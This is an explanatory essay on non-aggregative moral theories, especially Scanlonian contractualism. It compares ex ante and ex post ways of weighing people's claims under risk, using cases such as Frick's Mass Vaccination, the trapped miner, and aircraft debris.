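# Ex ante and ex post claims: how theories that refuse to add up harms should treat risk

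## Claims, prospects and outcomes

In a non-aggregative moral theory, many people's small complaints against an act cannot together outweigh one person's much larger complaint. The standard contrast is utilitarianism, which holds that people should always produce the greatest total well-being. It adds every gain and loss into a single sum, so the small stakes of enough people can outweigh any one person's stake, however large. The best-known non-aggregative theory is the contractualism of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sketched it in a 1982 essay and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

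Philosophers often test these theories on choices with known results, where it is clear what each person stands to lose. Real choices are seldom like that. A health ministry may be confident that a vaccine will kill about one recipient in a million without knowing which one. Does the person who will die have a very strong complaint against the ministry, or does every recipient have a very weak one? On the *ex ante* view (Latin for "from before"), a person's complaint depends on her *prospect* at the time of the choice, meaning the outcomes an option might bring her and their probabilities. On the *ex post* view ("from after"), it depends on what people suffer or gain in the outcomes themselves.

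### Reasonable rejection

According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The full formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, describes these as principles for the general regulation of behaviour and as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". The test is whether someone would have good enough reason to object, regardless of whether anyone actually agrees or objects. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a real or imaginary agreement. He also concedes that his original formulation has serious problems, but he stands by its underlying idea that people should be able to justify what they do to others.

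Under Scanlon's test, a person may object to a principle only because of what it means for her, not on behalf of a group or because the principle lowers the total of well-being in the world. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) adds that objections come from "standpoints", the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, so one person's odd tastes carry no weight. A person's objection need not concern her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that distributes benefits by race. Someone who loses out under it might lose just as much under a lottery, but she has an extra objection to the racial rule because it treats her race as a reason to give her less.

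Scanlon then compares these personal objections in pairs. He uses a rule from his 1982 essay, the Greater Burden Principle, which Suikkanen (2019) quotes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Under this rule, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you when every alternative would burden someone else much more. In practice, one finds the strongest objection to each option and chooses the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

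Philosophers in this debate usually speak of *claims* or *complaints*. A claim is one person's reason for or against an option, based on how that option affects her compared with the alternatives. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, holds that the strength of a claim to help depends on how much the person would gain and how badly off she would be without the gain. Neither factor always takes precedence, so a moderately well-off person with a great deal to gain can have a stronger claim than a badly off person with little to gain. The approach therefore differs from maximin, the rule that one should always do the most for whoever is worst off.

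### Refusing to add up

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the refusal to aggregate with a case called Death versus Headaches. You can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. If Ann's death is as bad as ten million headaches, a utilitarian will save Ann when the other group has nine million members and let her die when it has eleven million. A contractualist compares Ann's claim with each headache sufferer's claim separately and finds Ann's far stronger every time. Because the contractualist never adds the sufferers' claims together, she saves Ann however many sufferers there are.

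One-to-one comparison can also end in a tie. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Anyone she doesn't reach will drown. All six have equally strong claims, so strict one-to-one comparison seems to favour tossing a coin, which many contractualists find hard to accept. Scanlon replies that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that the other four, whose claims remain unbalanced, can object if the lifeguard ignores them.

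The strict view is harder to accept when the smaller harm is still grave. It implies that a hospital must save one young adult's life rather than prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia, or even a million. Many non-aggregationists reject this and adopt a more moderate position, *limited aggregation*, which allows people's claims to be added up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. Claims too weak to be relevant count for nothing against that strongest claim, however many people hold them.

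Voorhoeve, who defends a form of limited aggregation, reports an online survey of 532 people. The limited aggregationist answer, that some number of paraplegias outweighs one death but no number of headaches does, was chosen by 63.9 percent. Another 31.2 percent thought that no number of either could outweigh the death, and 4.1 percent thought that a large enough number of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in aggregation were over-represented. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the wider public, but it shows that the position has supporters beyond the few philosophers who have defended it in print.

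### Expected utility and two kinds of probability

Ann was certain to die without help. Such certainty is rare, according to the legal scholar Barbara Fried, whom Rüger quotes. If someone points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger, he is overwhelmingly likely to hurt you, but the gun may misfire, or he may have forgotten to load it.

The usual tool for comparing uncertain options is *expected utility*. One puts a number on how good each possible outcome would be for a person, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. In Rüger's example, Ann is a child who faces a deadly virus. A life in full health counts as 10, death as 0, and life with one paralysed leg as 8. One vaccine is certain to save her and certain to leave her with a paralysed leg, so its expected utility for her is 8. Another gives her a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000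 chance of death:

(0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99

The second vaccine is the better bet for Ann on these numbers. It still would be if she thought a paralysed leg a much smaller loss, as long as she rated life with a paralysed leg below 9.99.

This sum adds up one person's possible futures, weighted by their probability. It does not add one person's gains to another's, so someone who rejects aggregation can use it consistently. *Discounting* a possible harm, or someone's claim against it, means multiplying its size by the probability that the harm will occur.

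Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, distinguishes *epistemic* probability, which measures how confident someone should be given what she knows, from *objective* probability, which belongs to a chancy process in the world. If a well-shuffled card lies face down, the epistemic probability that it is red is one half for anyone who has not looked, but its colour is already fixed. By contrast, on the usual understanding of physics, nothing settles in advance whether a radioactive atom will decay within its half-life. The objective probability that it will is one half, and would remain so even for an observer who knew everything about the atom's present state.

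Steuwer notes that someone who knows the objective probability of an event should adopt it as her own degree of confidence. But a reasonable degree of confidence need not match the objective probability, as the card shows. The same is true in medicine. One child's genes may already guarantee that a vaccine won't protect her, while another child's protection may depend on a genuinely random event after the injection. If nobody can test for the gene, a doctor may reasonably assign both children the same odds of protection.

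### The Mass Vaccination case

The example that has organised much of the recent debate comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, in Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus threatens one million young children and will kill all of them if nobody acts. There is capacity to produce only one vaccine, which every child will then receive. Frick presents two separate cases, each of which pairs Vaccine 1 with one rival, and Rüger puts the three vaccines side by side:

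- **Vaccine 1** is certain to save every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving completely unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of getting no protection and dying. The children's results are independent of one another.
- **Vaccine 3** is certain to leave 999,000 children completely unharmed and certain to do nothing for the other 1,000, who will die. Doctors already know who these 1,000 are, because they share a known genetic trait.

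Frick calls the 1,000 children who would die under Vaccine 3 *doomed*, and those who would turn out to die under Vaccine 2 *luckless*. He treats the probabilities as epistemic. He also assumes that a paralysed leg, though a serious burden, is far less bad than dying in childhood, so a claim against death outweighs a claim against paralysis when the two are compared one to one.

Vaccine 2 will probably kill about as many children as Vaccine 3. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the actual number would almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. The probability that nobody dies is 0.999 to the power of 1,000,000, which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Anyone who chooses Vaccine 2 can therefore be almost certain that some child will die as a result.

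The claims can be expressed as numbers using Rüger's scale of 10, 8 and 0. Each entry below gives the strongest claim any single child has against each vaccine in the pair.

| Choice | Ex ante claims | Ex ante verdict | Ex post claims | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 against Vaccine 1; 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 | 2 against Vaccine 1; 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 |
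| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.998 against Vaccine 1; 0.008 against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 | 2 against Vaccine 1; 8 against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 against Vaccine 2; 9.99 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 | 10 against Vaccine 2; 10 against Vaccine 3 | Tie |

The choice between Vaccines 1 and 3 involves no risk, so the two views agree. A doomed child would die under Vaccine 3. Her claim against it is 8 rather than 10, because her alternative is life with a paralysed leg, not full health. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this, but it does not affect the result, since any other child's strongest claim against Vaccine 1 is only 2, for losing the use of a leg.

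The ex ante and ex post views disagree about Vaccine 2. On the ex ante view, each child's claim depends on her prospects before the choice is made. Vaccine 2 gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 8 points, which discounts to a claim of 0.008 against it. Vaccine 1 would deny her a 99.9 percent chance of being 2 points better off, which gives her a claim of 1.998 against it. Every child is in the same position, so none has a strong claim against Vaccine 2. The ex ante ranking is therefore Vaccine 2, then Vaccine 1, then Vaccine 3.

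On the ex post view, claims depend instead on the outcome Vaccine 2 would produce, in which some children die. Each of these children loses 8 points compared with life under Vaccine 1, and the loss is not discounted because in that outcome it has happened. Any one such loss outweighs a claim of 2, so the ex post view favors Vaccine 1. Vaccines 2 and 3 are tied, or nearly tied, on this view, since under either one some child dies who would otherwise have lived in full health.

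The ex post standpoint does not require hindsight. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, describes it as one from which people choose in advance but can "peek ahead" to see how a principle will turn out for them. Endörfer likewise stresses that the relevant outcome is the one to expect at the time of the choice, whatever happens later.

Both sides accept that some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that nobody can say which. Rüger reports Frick's distinction that with Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, whereas with Vaccine 3 there is someone who we know will die. This difference matters a great deal to defenders of the ex ante view, because only Vaccine 3 requires the chooser to justify a near-hopeless prospect to a particular child. Defenders of the ex post view hold that a child who dies under Vaccine 2 has as strong a claim as the child doomed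 under Vaccine 3, and that the chooser's ignorance of who she is does not weaken it.

Frick, Rahul Kumar and Aaron James have defended ex ante views. Sophia Reibetanz, Michael Otsuka, Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, and Rüger have defended ex post views. Scanlon's 1998 book is explicitly ex post, but by 2013 he had moved to an ex ante view, and he credited an early version of Frick's paper.

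## Working out claims from each person's prospects

Suikkanen compares the ex ante method of working out claims to a single person's decision under risk, carried out for everyone whom an option affects. It has four steps:

1. For each person, list the outcomes that each option might bring her. For Ann, one of the million children, these are a paralysed leg (8) under Vaccine 1, and full health (10) or death (0) under Vaccine 2.
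2. Work out each option's expected utility for that person. For Ann, Vaccine 1 comes to 8 and Vaccine 2 to 9.99.
3. Subtract one figure from the other. Vaccine 2 is better for Ann by 1.99, so she has a claim of that size against Vaccine 1 and, on balance, none against Vaccine 2.
4. Compare the claims one to one and choose the option against which the strongest claim is weakest. Every child has a claim of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and no child has one against Vaccine 2, so Vaccine 2 wins.

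One can also keep a person's possible gains and losses separate, which gives Ann claims of 1.998 against Vaccine 1 and 0.008 against Vaccine 2. The two methods agree when everyone's prospects are alike, but can disagree otherwise. Suppose that, compared with option Y, option X would leave Ann 10 points better off if a coin lands heads and 8 points worse off if it lands tails, and would certainly leave Bob 4.5 points worse off. If we keep Ann's possible gain and loss separate, the gain gives her a claim of 5 against Y, which outweighs Bob's claim of 4.5 against X. If we combine them, X is on balance better for Ann by only 1 point, so Bob's claim is much stronger. The second answer seems right, since Ann has little reason to care which option she gets.

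The result also depends on the scores. If a paralysed leg counts as 8, Vaccine 2 has the higher expected utility until its risk of death reaches 20 percent. At 19 percent its expected utility is 8.1, so the method would still favour it, although about 190,000 children would die. Many people who would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would reject one of 19 percent, perhaps because they think 8 is too low a score for life with one paralysed leg. If the score is 9.9, the cut-off falls to 1 percent. The scores are Rüger's, but Frick needs to assume only that escaping lifelong paralysis in one leg is worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

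### The argument from the single-person case

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view begins with a case in which one child, Ann, is the only person under threat and we care only about her. We would give her Vaccine 2 because it offers her the better prospect, and her interest seems to be the only thing we could base the decision on.

Frick argues that the choice for a million children breaks down into a million gambles of this kind. Each child faces the same outcomes at the same odds, so if Vaccine 2 is best for Ann, it is best for every child. Whatever then happens to a child, we can tell her that "we did what was in your own best interest", as Rüger puts the justification. We could not say this to any child if we had chosen Vaccine 1, so only Vaccine 2 meets contractualism's requirement of a justification to each person.

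If the argument works, ex ante Pareto is a principle of contractualist ethics. The principle requires choosing an option when it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option does. Critics reply that this can conflict with what the chooser would do if she knew all the facts. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

Frick supports the ex ante view with a second example, which Suikkanen reports. A child called Clara chooses between the same two vaccines for herself. She sensibly takes Vaccine 2 and dies, but has no reason to complain about the choice. Opponents of the view often say that an unlucky child among the million has a strong complaint, because it was certain that *someone* would die. But then her complaint is stronger than Clara's only because of what would have happened to other children had she been lucky. Frick regards this as another form of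 aggregation, which combines different people's losses across possible outcomes rather than within one outcome. He thinks a theory that admits only personal reasons should not allow it.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that certainty adds something to the unlucky child's complaint. But an ex post contractualist can instead hold that death is a full-sized loss for Clara too, and that Clara has no complaint because she chose to run the risk. A ministry made that choice for the million children. Ann is the closer parallel, since someone else decides for her, and her case supports Frick. Most people would think that a guardian who gave Ann Vaccine 2 had done right by her even if she died.

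A critic could deny that expected utility should settle the matter, even for one child. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some of them apply this extra weight to final outcomes, which counts against gambles with a disastrous downside. One simple method is to take the square root of each outcome's utility before averaging. Vaccine 1 then scores 2.83 and Vaccine 2 scores 3.16, so Ann should still get Vaccine 2. But if Vaccine 2 carried a 15 percent risk of death, its expected utility would be 8.5, above Vaccine 1's 8, while its weighted score would be 2.69, below Vaccine 1's 2.83. A prioritarian of this kind can therefore agree with Frick about Mass Vaccination and still deny that one should always do what is best for a person in expectation.

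### From one child to a million

Breaking the choice down also requires that nothing morally important gets lost. The chance that Vaccine 2 will lead to a death is 0.1 percent when Ann is the only patient, but virtually 100 percent when there are a million patients.

If an act can be justified to each person separately, is it justified overall? Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two attractive principles conflict. One is that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. The other is that you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as people do when they drive a friend to the airport to spare her the subway or serve a guest raw fish.

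The conflict arises when the choice is repeated. In a nearby room, someone has swallowed poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. You can bring him a reliable antidote, which is certain to save his life but won't help his headache, or a chancy one, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing completely and otherwise saves his life and cures the headache. If such tiny risks are acceptable, you may bring the chancy antidote. If a different person is in the same position each day, it seems that you may bring it to each of them too. After ten billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is above 99.99 percent. In a long enough series, it is nearly certain that about one patient in a billion will die while the rest lose their headaches. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about a particular distribution of benefits and harms, it is also wrong to make that distribution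 nearly certain. So either you may let one person die to cure enough headaches, or you may not take the tiny risk even once.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Dougherty quotes, thought that we should not ignore a very small chance when we will take that chance a very large number of times. This principle would block the step from one patient to all of them. But repetition does not raise the risk to any particular patient, which is still one in a billion on the last day, so it is hard to see what the last patient could object to that the first could not.

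Aaron James makes a remark that seems to help Parfit in a note to *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). The risk of killing someone on a trip to the store, he observes, may be too small for the driver to take into account, while the same risk over thousands of trips may matter to the authority that sets the traffic rules. This is clearly true of traffic, because a pedestrian's own risk adds up over thousands of other people's trips. But in Dougherty's example each patient takes the antidote only once, so no one's risk accumulates.

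An ex ante contractualist can give a better reply by rejecting the step from a distribution to its near-certainty. Dougherty sees no reason to deny that step, but the contractualist's theory provides one. Abandoning Jones is wrong because of his claim, and no patient in the series ever has a claim like his. This reply is consistent, but it means she can no longer say that it is always wrong to let someone die to rid many others of headaches. She can say only that it is wrong when someone has a strong enough claim against it at the time of the choice.

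### Scanlon's change of mind

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view in 1998 because of a different worry. A rule might require doctors to pick a tiny minority of people at random and subject them, against their will, to painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the research benefits everyone enough and the chance of being picked is small enough, the rule improves every person's prospects. Suikkanen explains that the ex ante view then seems to leave nobody with a reasonable objection to the rule.

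Frick answers with what he calls a *decomposition test*, which divides a rule into successive acts, whereas the single-person argument divided a group into persons. A rule that involves several voluntary acts is acceptable only if people can justify each act to everyone at the time they do it. The experiment rule fails when the doctors seize an unwilling subject, because by then her risk is no longer small. Vaccine 2 passes because nobody does anything further to the unlucky children after the injection, and the virus causes their harm.

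James considers a harder version, in which only a lottery of forced experiments could produce advances that would save millions of lives. He thinks the answer then depends on how much weight each person's interest in controlling her own body has against the chance of saving lives, and on whether that interest rules out some considerations altogether. He thinks the probability of being chosen is irrelevant.

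The ex post view also had a serious problem, because it seems to forbid too much. Building bridges and flying aircraft will almost certainly kill somebody sooner or later. In 1998 Scanlon tried to allow for such activities by asking whether people had taken reasonable precautions. James replies that if a death counts in full, the burden of further precautions can never outweigh it, so on the ex post view "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer). Scanlon endorsed the ex ante view in 2013, in a reply to the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska. By then, the decomposition test had given contractualists a way to accept risky activities without also accepting forced experiments.

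### James, Kumar and Lenman

Philosophers in this camp agree that the relevant time is before the outcome, but they differ over what goes into a claim.

James's view is closest to Frick's. He argues that if objections depend on actual outcomes, contractualism condemns most public policy, but if they depend only on expected outcomes, it is not obvious how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's expected gains and losses. He takes the ex ante side and tries to show that contractualism can still separate the adding-up that public life needs from the kind that sacrifices individuals. He also accepts that an ex ante contractualist must firmly deny moral luck, the idea that chance can affect whether someone acted wrongly. On this view, if two ministers make the same choice on the same evidence and a child dies in only one of their countries, both acted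 equally well.

But James does not always discount claims by probability. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You can clear it, but you will catch pneumonia. If you don't, one of them is certain to hit it and suffer an injury ten times as bad as your illness. Simple discounting gives each labourer a claim of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 against your claim of 1, so you need not clear the mine. James instead treats the case as an easy rescue, in which each labourer has a substantial chance of death and you face only a mild illness, and he does not discount their claims to assistance by the odds of being the victim. This gives the answer most people want, but it raises the question of why the same reasoning does not apply to the children whom Vaccine 2 fails to protect. James could say that a duty to rescue rests on how important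 it is to get help when one needs it, however unlikely one is to need it, but those children need help too.

According to Suikkanen, Kumar measures risk by how often harm occurs in a population. Kumar permits imposing risk only under certain conditions. In a passage Endörfer quotes, he says that a principle permitting commercial flying must require airlines to take due care and must give anyone injured by falling debris a claim to compensation. Compensation improves the prospects of people on the ground, so they can object to any principle that withholds it when the airlines could easily pay.

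Lenman (2008) takes a position between the ex ante and ex post views. *Contractualism and risk imposition* asks why it can be reasonable to accept the *risk* of a harm that nobody may inflict on us directly. One of Lenman's examples, which Dougherty borrows, is a person who kisses a lover despite a minute chance of passing on a deadly disease. In Suikkanen's summary, people make their objections after the event but must judge an act by what the agent knew when she did it. A victim therefore has a much weaker objection to a harm that the agent had reason to think very improbable. James doubts that this position is stable. If the victim objects to the harm itself, the agent's ignorance is only a consideration on the other side, and it will seldom outweigh a premature death. Lenman's proposal gives the same answers as an ex ante theory only if the agent's knowledge changes what the victim may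 object to, and the two are then hard to tell apart.

### Interests that conflict from the start

Mass Vaccination is an easy case for the ex ante view in one respect, because the same option gives everyone the best prospects. Frick calls a choice *competitive* when every option that is good for some people's prospects is bad for others'. In a competitive choice, no one can justify an option to each person by saying it is in her interest, so the theory has to compare people's claims instead.

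Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. He and ten million others in his position each have a one in a million chance of being hit by debris in their lifetime, so about ten of them will be. Since Jeb's discounted claim is tiny, the ex ante view allows the planes to fly. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, defends a much stricter ex ante rule based on consent: regulators should permit a risky activity only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They can meet this standard with strict safety rules or by passing on some of the benefits to people such as Jeb.

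Suppose debris severs Jeb's left arm, and $500,000 would make up for the loss. An insurance-style scheme would pay that sum to each victim. Alternatively, everyone under the flight path could get 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Endörfer points out that the two schemes have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person would prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. An ex ante contractualist would then have to tell the injured Jeb that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer rightly calls this callous. Morgan-Knapp's rule gives no protection if the expected loss is worth only 50 cents.

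One reply is that most people are risk-averse and would want the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would still prefer a large enough payment in advance, such as $10,000. For ten million people, that is $100 billion, against an expected $5 million for the insurance scheme. He notes that contractualists may object only to what each contributor has to pay, not to the total, and that with enough contributors each share could be small. His figure may seem too convenient, since no sensible airline or government would pay it. Still, the ex ante view gives no *principled* reason to pay Jeb after the accident rather than before it, which is a real weakness. Kumar thinks that we would at least owe Jeb help under a general duty to aid people when the burden on us is small. Endörfer replies that if this duty is generous enough to make up for the loss of an arm, the ex post view can permit flying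 too, and the ex ante view loses one of its main advantages.

Frick's example is Miners. Jones is trapped in a mineshaft and will die unless we mount an expensive rescue. For the same money, we could make the mine safer and cut each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. We would then expect to save two lives instead of one.

Frick argues that we should save Jones. If we could either save Ann from certain death or reduce Bob's risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent, he says, we should clearly help Ann. Each of the 100 miners has exactly the same claim as Bob. On the scale used for the vaccines, that claim is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, while Jones's is 10. Contractualists do not add the miners' claims together, which would give 20, so Jones's claim is 50 times as strong as any that competes with it. On Frick's account, an ex post contractualist must instead compare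 one death with two, treat the strongest claims on each side as equal, and let the greater number decide. Frick objects that this gives some future victim a stronger claim than Bob's merely because there are 99 other miners.

Rüger doubts that the ex post view implies choosing the safety work over saving Jones. The safety work would prevent two deaths in expectation, but the chance that it would prevent exactly two is about 27 percent, and the chance of at least two is about 60 percent. An ex post contractualist can take this uncertainty into account, and may well save Jones.

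Frick presents his argument as a defence of giving priority to identified lives over statistical ones, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Jones wins because so much of the risk falls on him alone, not because we know his name. Even if we knew the names of all 100 other miners, each would still have only a 2 percent stake in the decision. As Rüger notes, the concentration of risk gives no reason to favour identified people when the competing claims are equally strong, and it leaves open what to say about victims who are already doomed but whom nobody can identify.

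The verdict also depends on when we work out the claims. Suppose the company had to set its policy before the accident, knowing that one of its 101 miners would be trapped but not which one. If it always pays for the rescue, it should expect 3 deaths, a risk of 2.97 percent for each miner. If it spends the money on safety, it should expect 2 deaths, including the trapped miner's, a risk of 1.98 percent each. All 101 miners, Jones included, would have reason to vote for safety. Frick measures claims at the time of the choice. His decomposition test, which also protects people from forced experiments, commits him to this because it would require the company to justify its decision to Jones at the moment it left him in the shaft.

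Not everyone in the ex ante camp agrees with Frick about this kind of case. In a talk on whether to cure one patient or vaccinate many people at risk, Kumar argues that contractualists must choose vaccination whenever more people would survive. He finds it hard to explain why curing the patient seems better when the expected number of survivors is the same. Looking at people's risks before anyone knows who will fall ill is one way to reach his verdict on vaccination, but it risks turning contractualism into utilitarianism. If we go back to a point where each person has an equal chance of being anyone, the best prospect for everyone is the highest average well-being. The economist John Harsanyi used that argument to defend utilitarianism, and James takes care to distinguish contractualism from it.

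Frick's choice of time avoids that danger but causes a different problem when the group is larger. If there were 1,000 other miners in the mine, the safety work would save an expected 20 lives, and with 10,000 it would save an expected 200. Each miner's claim is still 0.2, so on the ex ante view we should still rescue Jones. Frick admits that with 1,000 miners this "goes too far". He thinks we should let Jones die once expected deaths reach some number, which he does not specify, and he appeals to principles outside contractualism to explain why.

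## Working out claims from the possible outcomes

Frick measures the miners' claims by their small risks beforehand, whereas an ex post theorist starts from the deaths that would follow. When an option is sure, or almost sure, to harm somebody, her method has three steps:

1. For each option, foresee the pattern of gains and losses. The chooser needs to know what positions people will end up in, but not who will be in which.
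2. In each pattern, find the person who does worst compared with how she would have done under the alternative. Give her a claim equal to the whole of that loss.
3. Compare these claims one to one, as on the ex ante view. If the strongest claims are equal, many ex post theorists let the greater number decide.

In Reibetanz's minefield case, one labourer will suffer the whole injury if you stay in bed. His claim therefore has a strength of 10, not the discounted 0.1. It outweighs your claim of 1 against catching pneumonia, so you must clear the mine.

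Suikkanen describes the method as comparing worlds that are alike except for the moral principle people have adopted. People act differently in each world, so their lives go differently, and each person objects to a principle based on the burdens it has brought her.

### Scanlon's losers and Reibetanz's labourers

Scanlon first argued for this approach in his 1982 essay, in a passage that Fried quotes. He denied that the equal-chance choice on which Harsanyi based his utilitarianism even shows that nobody could reasonably reject the principle chosen. Some people, whom he calls the Losers, might do extremely badly under that principle when some alternative would leave nobody nearly as badly off. They would then seem to have good grounds for complaint, because having once had the same chances as everyone else does not make their lives any better.

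In 1998 he applied the idea to risk. He wrote that we can start assessing a principle by asking whether the heaviest burden it places on anyone is a reason to reject it, and that we should not discount this burden by the probability that anyone will bear it. Taken literally, this gives a full-strength claim to a victim who may never exist. Fried concludes that on this reading even a remote chance of killing someone counts as heavily as a certain death.

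Reibetanz's version is more cautious. She gives a person a full-strength claim only when we know that somebody will suffer the loss, but she does so "even if we cannot identify the person in advance" (quoted by Endörfer). If you knew that a labourer called Tom would step on the mine, his claim of 10 would clearly outweigh your claim of 1. If you knew only that one of the hundred would step on it, the injury would be just as bad for him, and clearing the mine would burden you just as much. Not knowing his name doesn't change how much anyone stands to lose.

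An ex ante theorist can reply that the victim's identity may be unsettled, not just unknown. Before the labourers start work, each of them may have a 1 percent risk of stepping on the mine, while it is false of every one of them that he is going to step on it. On this view, discounting Tom's claim does not ignore any fact about him. The reply seems strongest when chance has yet to settle who the victim will be, and weakest when that is already settled and we just don't know who it is.

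Scanlon's examples show how hard it is to apply his rule consistently. A technician is trapped in a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. We can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must free him. But he also thinks we may build a new network of transmitters to improve reception, even though some construction workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as the technician's, so long as the workers consent and the builders take adequate precautions. He says that leaving the technician in pain would withhold aid from someone who needs it, whereas the builders would only fail to prevent accidents. Fried suspects the real difference is that we know about the technician's injury but only predict the workers'. If she is right, Scanlon was already discounting harms that had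 not yet happened.

### Does the view forbid ordinary life?

Elizabeth Ashford, who has written on how demanding Scanlon's theory is, pressed the objection with the case of air travel. As Endörfer presents the case, the passengers get all the benefit, while a separate group, the people under the flight paths, bears all the risk. Kumar's farmer Jeb, who faces a one in a million risk, belongs to the second group.

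Suppose, as rough figures on the scale used for the vaccines, that Jeb loses 2 points if he loses an arm and a keen traveller loses 0.5 if she can never fly. On the ex ante view, Jeb's claim against air travel is 2 × 0.000001, or 0.000002, which is far less than the traveller's 0.5, so the planes may fly. About ten people will suffer injuries like Jeb's, and on the ex post view each of them has a claim of 2, so the planes must stay on the ground. Ashford thought it would be "extremely burdensome" to avoid all behaviour that might harm people who do not benefit from it.

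Fried extends the objection to almost everything people do. She uses the philosopher John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for a world in which somebody can veto nearly every act. Few people would agree to die so that others could avoid chickenpox or have a new bridge, and on the ex post view, those who would die can object. In one of her examples, a city wants to build a sports stadium, which 100,000 people a year would each value at $100. With $1 million of safety precautions, the building work is expected to kill four passers-by. Spending $10 million reduces the expected deaths to two, and spending $50 billion reduces them to one, but no amount of money reduces them to zero. Since no spectator's $100 of enjoyment can outweigh a passer-by's life, she argues, a consistent ex post contractualist can't build the stadium, however much the city spends on safety.

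Scanlon thought a ban on such activities would be "too confining", so he appealed to reasonable precautions. Fried asks what "reasonable" means. In her example, raising spending on precautions from $1 million to $10 million saves two lives at $4.5 million each, while saving the next life costs nearly $50 billion. Almost everyone would stop at $10 million, but the obvious reason is that the last life costs too much to save, which is cost-benefit reasoning. A contractualist could instead look at each contributor's share. If 100 million taxpayers paid for the most expensive precautions, each would pay about $500, and $500 can't outweigh a life in a one-to-one comparison. This reasoning differs from cost-benefit analysis, but it would require the city to spend $50 billion or give up the stadium.

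A more promising reply concerns what a ban would do to each person over a lifetime. Scanlon notes that contractualists assess general principles, so they should consider what living under a general ban would be like. They may also add up one person's burdens, since the same person bears them all. The traveller can therefore object to a whole life without flying, which might prevent her from pursuing a career or ever visiting some relatives. If these burdens total more than 2 points, her claim outweighs that of someone who loses an arm. The total is very unlikely to reach 10, so the claim of someone the debris kills would still outweigh hers.

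The reply gets stronger as the ban gets wider. A person who could not drive, use electricity or enter any building that had put workers at risk would lose a great deal, possibly including years of life. But if a society can ban only flying, the traveller's claim covers only what flying adds to her life, and the victim's claim is again stronger. Fried thinks bundling activities together does not solve the problem, because a few people will still lose heavily over a lifetime. She also finds Scanlon's remarks about the burden of a ban hard to tell apart from ordinary adding up across people, and thinks he is the one who must explain the difference.

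Banning a risky activity sometimes kills people too. Endörfer discusses James's example of ambulances, which most people think may break the usual traffic rules. Suppose that one pedestrian will die if ambulances speed, and two patients will die if they don't. The strongest claims on each side are equal, so the second patient's claim breaks the tie and the ambulances may speed. They may not run red lights to deliver cold medicine, because nobody's claim to cold medicine is comparable to a pedestrian's claim to life. The same reasoning may justify many ordinary activities. If people who can't fly drive instead, and some of them die on the roads, then a ban on flying also causes deaths.

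Fried objects that if we look only at the worst that could happen, every choice is a tie, because any option might kill someone. We would then always break the tie by counting people, so the ex post view would still aggregate harms, only in two steps. This is a good objection to Scanlon's 1998 wording, which ignores probability. It does not apply to Reibetanz's version, under which a possible death has full weight only if we know that someone will die.

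In the remaining cases, a practice will kill people and a ban would deprive everyone else only of minor goods. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view prohibits these practices, and thinks it may be right to. He suggests that perhaps we should not route planes over homes when we can't compensate the people below, or allow building work until we no longer expect it to kill a worker. He finds it more callous to say that we may foreseeably cause irreversible harm to secure minor goods for ourselves. This position is reasonable for flight paths but harder to accept for speed limits, which he also mentions. Under almost any limit, someone will die who would have survived under a lower one, so traffic would have to keep slowing down until the delays themselves killed people or did comparable harm.

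### Expected victims and near-certain victims

Ashford's objection refers to any risk, "however remote". Endörfer fairly replies that the ex post view gives a harm full weight only when it is foreseeable. Driving to the shops once will almost certainly kill nobody, so no victim has a full-strength claim against that trip.

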